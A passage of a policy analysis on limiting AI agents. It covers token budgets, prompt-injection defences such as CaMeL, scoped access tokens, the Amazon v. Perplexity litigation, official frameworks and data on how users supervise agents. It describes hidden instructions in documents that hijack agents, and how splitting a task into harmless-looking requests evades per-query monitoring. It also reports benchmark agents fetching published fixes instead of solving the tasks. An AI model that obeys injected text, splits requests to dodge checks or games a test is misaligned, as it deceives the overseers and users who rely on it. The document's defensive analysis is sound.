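A ban on tools would be more effective, because a model that can only answer questions can't enter a network by itself. But switching off the provider's official tool interface wouldn't be enough, because a customer's own software can take a command from the model's text and run it.

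### Limiting what an agent can reach

Liu and Han's experiment accidentally tested a limit on access. In early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71 percent of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair from the software site GitHub instead of working it out. The researchers discarded those runs and removed the shortcut by cutting off all network access except the connection to the model.

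The number of tools is a less useful measure. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model a single tool, a command line, yet it did about as well as harnesses with many tools. An agent can run almost any program from a command line, so a rule that allowed only one tool would restrict it very little. A rule could restrict the agent far more by limiting which files, accounts and websites the tool can reach.

Other designs fix an agent's steps before it sees anything an outsider could have written. They are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows a harmful instruction in an email or web page as though it came from the user. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) distinguishes designs that make such an instruction ineffective from monitors that watch for an attack.

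The best-known preventive design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send her a document:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with the steps "find the address", "find the document" and "send".
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address.
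3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security rule before it sends anything.

A hidden instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that read the instruction can't add one. If the notes contain a false address, the security rule may stop the document from being sent there. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

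Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, along with planted instructions. With its security guarantee in force, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 percent completed by an unprotected system.

Planning in advance reduces performance more when an agent normally has to look at its environment to decide what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen. A planner writes out every step in advance, with alternatives for what might appear. This design achieved at most 57 percent of the best models' performance on a standard test of computer use. An attacker who changes what is on the screen may still push the agent into the wrong one of its permitted alternatives.

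CaMeL's guarantee has limits too. Somebody has to write the security rules, and an email with false claims can still mislead a user even if the system summarizes it accurately. More importantly for regulation, the design protects users from outsiders but doesn't stop a malicious user from harming others, because it bases its plan on the user's request and carries it out faithfully.

Pramod and colleagues point out that a user can sometimes split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, so enforcing rules on single queries requires looking at multiple queries together.

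### Comparing the model with the conditions

A few studies changed both the model and how it was run, which allows a rough comparison. One is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, and Liu and Han report its results.

| Comparison | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, 45 hard software tasks | Up to 14 points | 51 to 60 points between the weakest and strongest |
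| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points across five harnesses | 16.8 points across twelve models |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, software tasks | 15.6 points for GPT-4o | 24.2 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 |
| Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, software tasks | 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for GPT-5 | 22 points between those two models |

In three of the four comparisons, changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. But the result depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Liu and Han's models ranged from a small one that runs on local hardware to Claude Opus 5.5. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a test in which six leading models, all run in a standard harness, scored within 4.9 points of each other. With models that close, the harness could easily matter more than the model.

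Token budgets have a larger effect, at least for hacking. AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, multiplied the horizon by about seven. At that rate, better models would take about 13 months to achieve the same increase on the smaller budget.

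That is a strong argument for including run conditions in regulation. A regulator who tests a model with a small budget may approve a model that is far more capable when a customer spends $50 running it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Any safety threshold based on capability needs to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, or two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model crosses it.

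The evidence also supports regulating the model. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks with a single tool and the simplest harness. The weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 or 11 with one of the fullest harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) finds that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on one group of tasks, though that result comes from only seven models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens on four of six sets of tasks, counting only tasks that each model could solve. A restriction that limits today's model may therefore have little effect on its successor.

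AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. Newer models benefit more from large token budgets: AISI estimates that the rate of progress over the past year was about 60 percent higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. So a fixed token cap can suppress more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and still let the new model do more than the old one could.

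A token cap therefore delays access to a given level of ability but doesn't prevent it. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models AISI tested could manage hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. If the 4.7-month doubling continued, the same cap would allow 14-hour tasks about 13 months later. To keep models limited to two-hour tasks, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would also stop legitimate users from finishing work they could do the year before.

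## Limits on agents in products, courts and official guidance

Unlike a law on face searches, a law on agents can't rely on a count of records. A count of steps is a poor substitute, because an agent that may take 20 steps is hardly different from one that may take 21. Bounded access fixes an agent's tools, data, steps or time in advance, while open-ended access leaves them to the agent. A lawmaker who wants to separate the two has to combine several smaller limits.

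### Limits that a regulator could check

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is the degree to which it decides how to reach a goal. Action-space is easier to inspect, because an auditor can read the list of accounts an agent may use, or try a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it. Autonomy depends partly on written instructions, which a model may not follow.

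| Limit | What a regulator could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The programs and services the agent can call | One broad tool, such as a browser, replaces many narrow ones |
| Read or write permission | Whether a test change to a record fails | Reading alone can do harm if the agent can pass on what it reads |
| Spending | A ceiling that a bank or payment service enforces | Several agents can exceed it together |
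| Steps | The number of actions in the log | One step can start a long program |
| Running time | Start and stop times | A faster model does more in each minute |
| Parallel copies | Active sessions under one account | The user can open more accounts |
| Human approval | Who approved which action, and when | The person may approve without reading |

Limits on time and spending do little unless they cover all copies of an agent together. If a company lets each agent run for an hour and spend $200, 50 agents running at once get 50 hours and $10,000. The cap should therefore apply to the person or organisation that authorised the agents. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. That would let an organisation count its own agents, though current identity systems have difficulty with helper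 agents created by other agents.

The framework also recommends limits enforced by software over limits only written in a prompt. If an agent shouldn't delete records, the database should block the deletion regardless of the agent's instructions. A regulator can test this block without knowing anything about the model.

Some companies already limit agents by type of action. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in the framework, scored every type of internal IT request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, which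 is doubtful because someone given access by mistake may read the files before the company withdraws it.

The Dayos agent chooses how to diagnose a fault but can't always apply the repair, so it would be hard to classify under a statute that labeled each agent as either bounded or open-ended. A rule about particular actions looks more workable. It could require a new human decision before an agent spends more than a set sum, permanently deletes data or gives another program access to an account, and leave the agent free to choose its other steps.

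### Booking a flight with a scoped token

Suppose Maria wants an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for under $500. She could give it her airline password. The airline would then see an ordinary login, and the agent could do anything Maria can do, including cancelling her other trips. To stop the agent, she would have to change the password.

A scoped access token is a safer way to delegate the task. It is a long string of characters that the airline issues so that one program can act for one customer. The airline records what the token allows and when it expires, so the token works like a valet key that starts a car but doesn't open the boot. The booking could go as follows:

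1. The agent sends Maria to the airline's own website, where she signs in. The agent never sees her password.
2. The airline shows her what the agent is requesting, which is permission to search for flights and buy one ticket for up to $500 in the next 24 hours. Maria agrees.
3. The airline gives the agent a token, and the agent attaches it to every request. The airline checks each request against the recorded limits and rejects a fare of $620.
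4. The airline logs the time, the customer, the agent, the action and the result.
5. The token expires after 24 hours, or sooner if Maria cancels it on her account page.

Much of this already works through OAuth, the standard that lets one app use an account held with another. Developers are also building OAuth into the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. OAuth permissions are often simple labels such as "read bookings", so the airline would have to define and enforce the price ceiling itself.

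The airline sees only its own part of the trip. If Maria gives the agent a $500 limit at each of an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm, it can spend $1,500, and only her bank could enforce a lower total. Cancelling the token doesn't cancel a ticket the agent has already bought. The airline also can't tell if the agent chose the wrong Friday, because the request is valid either way. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks the agent, the token limits the loss at the airline to one ticket. Agent designs that fix the plan in advance may prevent the hijacking.

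Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses a similar arrangement for its payroll, according to its case study in the framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the largest total transfer it may make. Separate secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details and blocks any action the credential does not allow. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives the sensitive data.

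IMDA advises that an agent's authority should be narrow, limited to a period or session, and impossible to transfer. It also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that existing systems mostly use fixed permissions, while an agent on a complicated task may need permissions that change as it works.

Tokens also let the airline refuse any agent it dislikes, because the airline has to build the system that issues them. An agent that operates Maria's own browser, where she has already signed in, needs no token and no cooperation from the airline. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this second method for more than a year.

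### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products couldn't enter the store. Perplexity decided not to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the agent identified itself.

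In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) also accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk, citing terms of use that gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and an attack on user choice.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

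The first ruling gave the site's permission more weight than the user's. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the agent out of Amazon's password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her ruling was supported by a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook withdraw another company's access even though users had shared their login details with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

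The Ninth Circuit soon paused the injunction and set it aside on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a panel of three that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The law applies to people and companies that access a computer, and the court treated the Assistant as a tool. On these facts, the customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so the court did not need to decide whether the access was authorised.

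The court also worried that a customer who asked the Assistant to buy soap might have helped Perplexity break a criminal law, if Perplexity had broken one. American courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the way that avoids liability.

The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, or under this law if it controlled the agent differently, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers would contact Amazon directly, so a court might treat it differently even if the customer made the same request and got the same product. This is an odd basis for regulating agents, because the result depends on which computer contacts the store and has little to do with how much the agent may spend or whether anyone approves the purchase.

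Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling applies only to the facts then before the court.

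Under the contract argument, an agent still needs the site's permission, because customers can't authorise an agent that their own contract with the site forbids. When Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". No court has yet ruled on the contract argument in this case.

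Amazon has both protective and commercial reasons for wanting a veto. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider contest over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025.

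A law could require agents to identify themselves and restrict a site's reasons for refusing them. European payments law offers a partial model, since banks must let licensed companies use a customer's payment account when the customer consents. A bank can recognise the company and log what it does, but it can't refuse simply because the company is a competitor. A similar rule for shops would need a licensing body and someone to decide which security objections were genuine.

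### What official texts attach to

Singapore's framework is the most detailed official text on agents' permissions. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, published the current version in May and made a small update in June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

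Under the framework, organisations should give each agent the least access it needs and require human approval at important points. These include payments, permanent deletions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the system can't reach the human supervisor, it should refuse the action. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two companies could both follow the framework with spending limits of $50 and $50,000.

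In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and asked for comments on agents' security and on how to identify and authorise them. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* explains that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing access systems could handle agents. NIST's work isn't binding, but regulators and government buyers often adopt its standards. A standard way to identify an agent and state its permissions would make any later law on permissions much easier to enforce.

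The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. Besides the threshold for training computation, its criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Other duties depend on what a system is used for. An agent that filters job applications would normally count as high-risk, so people would have to be able to oversee and stop it once the postponed duties apply. An agent that books flights normally wouldn't count as high-risk, even if it had unlimited access to someone's bank account. European data protection law covers personal data that agents handle, and France's regulator, the CNIL, has published a note on the subject, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

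Three proposals in the US Congress focus on models and developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
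- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

None of the measures that Transformer describes directly limits an agent's permissions, though the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest. A developer that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to ship it with narrow permissions, or to refuse customers who want broad ones. But the customer often decides which accounts an agent can reach, and a rule that makes the developer pay for everything gives the customer less reason to be careful.

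| Text | Status | What it mainly limits | Effect on an agent that books flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Permissions and approval | The organisation running it should restrict its accounts and approve payments |
| NIST's identity project | Voluntary, in development | Identification and authorisation | An airline could recognise it and check its authority |
| EU AI Act | Law, partly in force | Large models and high-risk uses | The model may have duties attached, but the booking usually doesn't |
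| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Models and developers | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Models before release | The model may need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models and developers | The developer may pay for unintended harm to others |

Binding and proposed laws mostly concern models, developers or uses, while the documents on agents' permissions are voluntary. By contrast, the EU and Australia limit face searches by statute, perhaps because police had used such searches for years before the laws passed.

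### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best public data on how people supervise agents. The data come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent work uninterrupted.

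By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users do this in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

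That interpretation is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting don't show that they are catching dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Others had enough help or had changed their minds. People may well watch closely for errors in the code and pay less attention to which files the agent can reach.

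In the API data, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, where a plan can go wrong in more ways, at 67 percent of calls compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks.

The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would include at least one about 55 percent of the time. Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, like sending customer emails, so many runs would have none and some would have dozens. Anthropic can't check this from the data because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session.

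That gap also limits what a law could require of model providers, because a provider that can't tell which requests belong together can't enforce a cap on an agent's steps or running time. The company that operates the harness could measure both, and so could a bank or airline that issues a token, at least for its own part of the task.

The figures have other gaps:

- They cover one provider, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls.
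- Claude classified the actions itself, and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 percent.
- Some risky actions were probably tests, and some agents may have had human review that Anthropic couldn't see.
- The data end in early 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and later models.

Software is also unusually easy to supervise, according to the study. A programmer can run the code and restore an earlier version if it fails. Maria can't test a flight before the agent buys it, so she may supervise the agent quite differently.

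### Open-endedness and approval by habit

The main objection to legal limits on agents is that they remove what people pay for. A user who could list every step in advance would have less need of an agent. If the law instead allows open-ended work but requires approval for each action, people will soon click "yes" without reading. Anthropic reports in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At one approval request a minute, they would make 1,200 decisions a week.

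Anthropic argues that a rule requiring approval of every action an agent takes would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents and gains from light rules, but its usage data support the claim about friction.

The standard it suggests is harder to check than the one it rejects, because an inspector can confirm that a stop button exists but not that anyone is paying attention. Intervention can also come too late, since an agent can buy a ticket or send an email in a second or two, before a person watching understands what is happening. Monitoring suits actions that can be undone, but someone needs to approve a payment or deletion beforehand.

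If the law required approval only for those actions, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would ask about roughly four of them, at the rate in Anthropic's data. People are more likely to read four requests than 500. But deciding which actions belong in the group is difficult. Refundable bookings look harmless one at a time, but an agent that made 1,000 of them could still empty an account until the refunds arrived.

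Limits on an agent's reach address the complaint about open-endedness more directly. An agent confined to one project folder and a $500 token can still plan freely, try several approaches and change course. It is less useful when a task unexpectedly requires another account, because the user has to grant a new permission, but this also gives the user a chance to reconsider the task.

Products offer approvals that last for different lengths of time. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, and permission to run a particular command can be permanent. But if a user has approved a command that fetches a web page and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require approval again. The case study in Singapore's framework describes these controls but doesn't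 measure whether they improve users' decisions.

To detect reviewers who approve an agent's actions out of habit, IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change those actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything in two seconds probably isn't reading, but a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. To distinguish these cases, a regulator could require companies to insert occasional requests that a careful person should refuse, such as a payment to an unknown account, and report how many their staff approve. The test would have to run in a system where approved payments don't go through.
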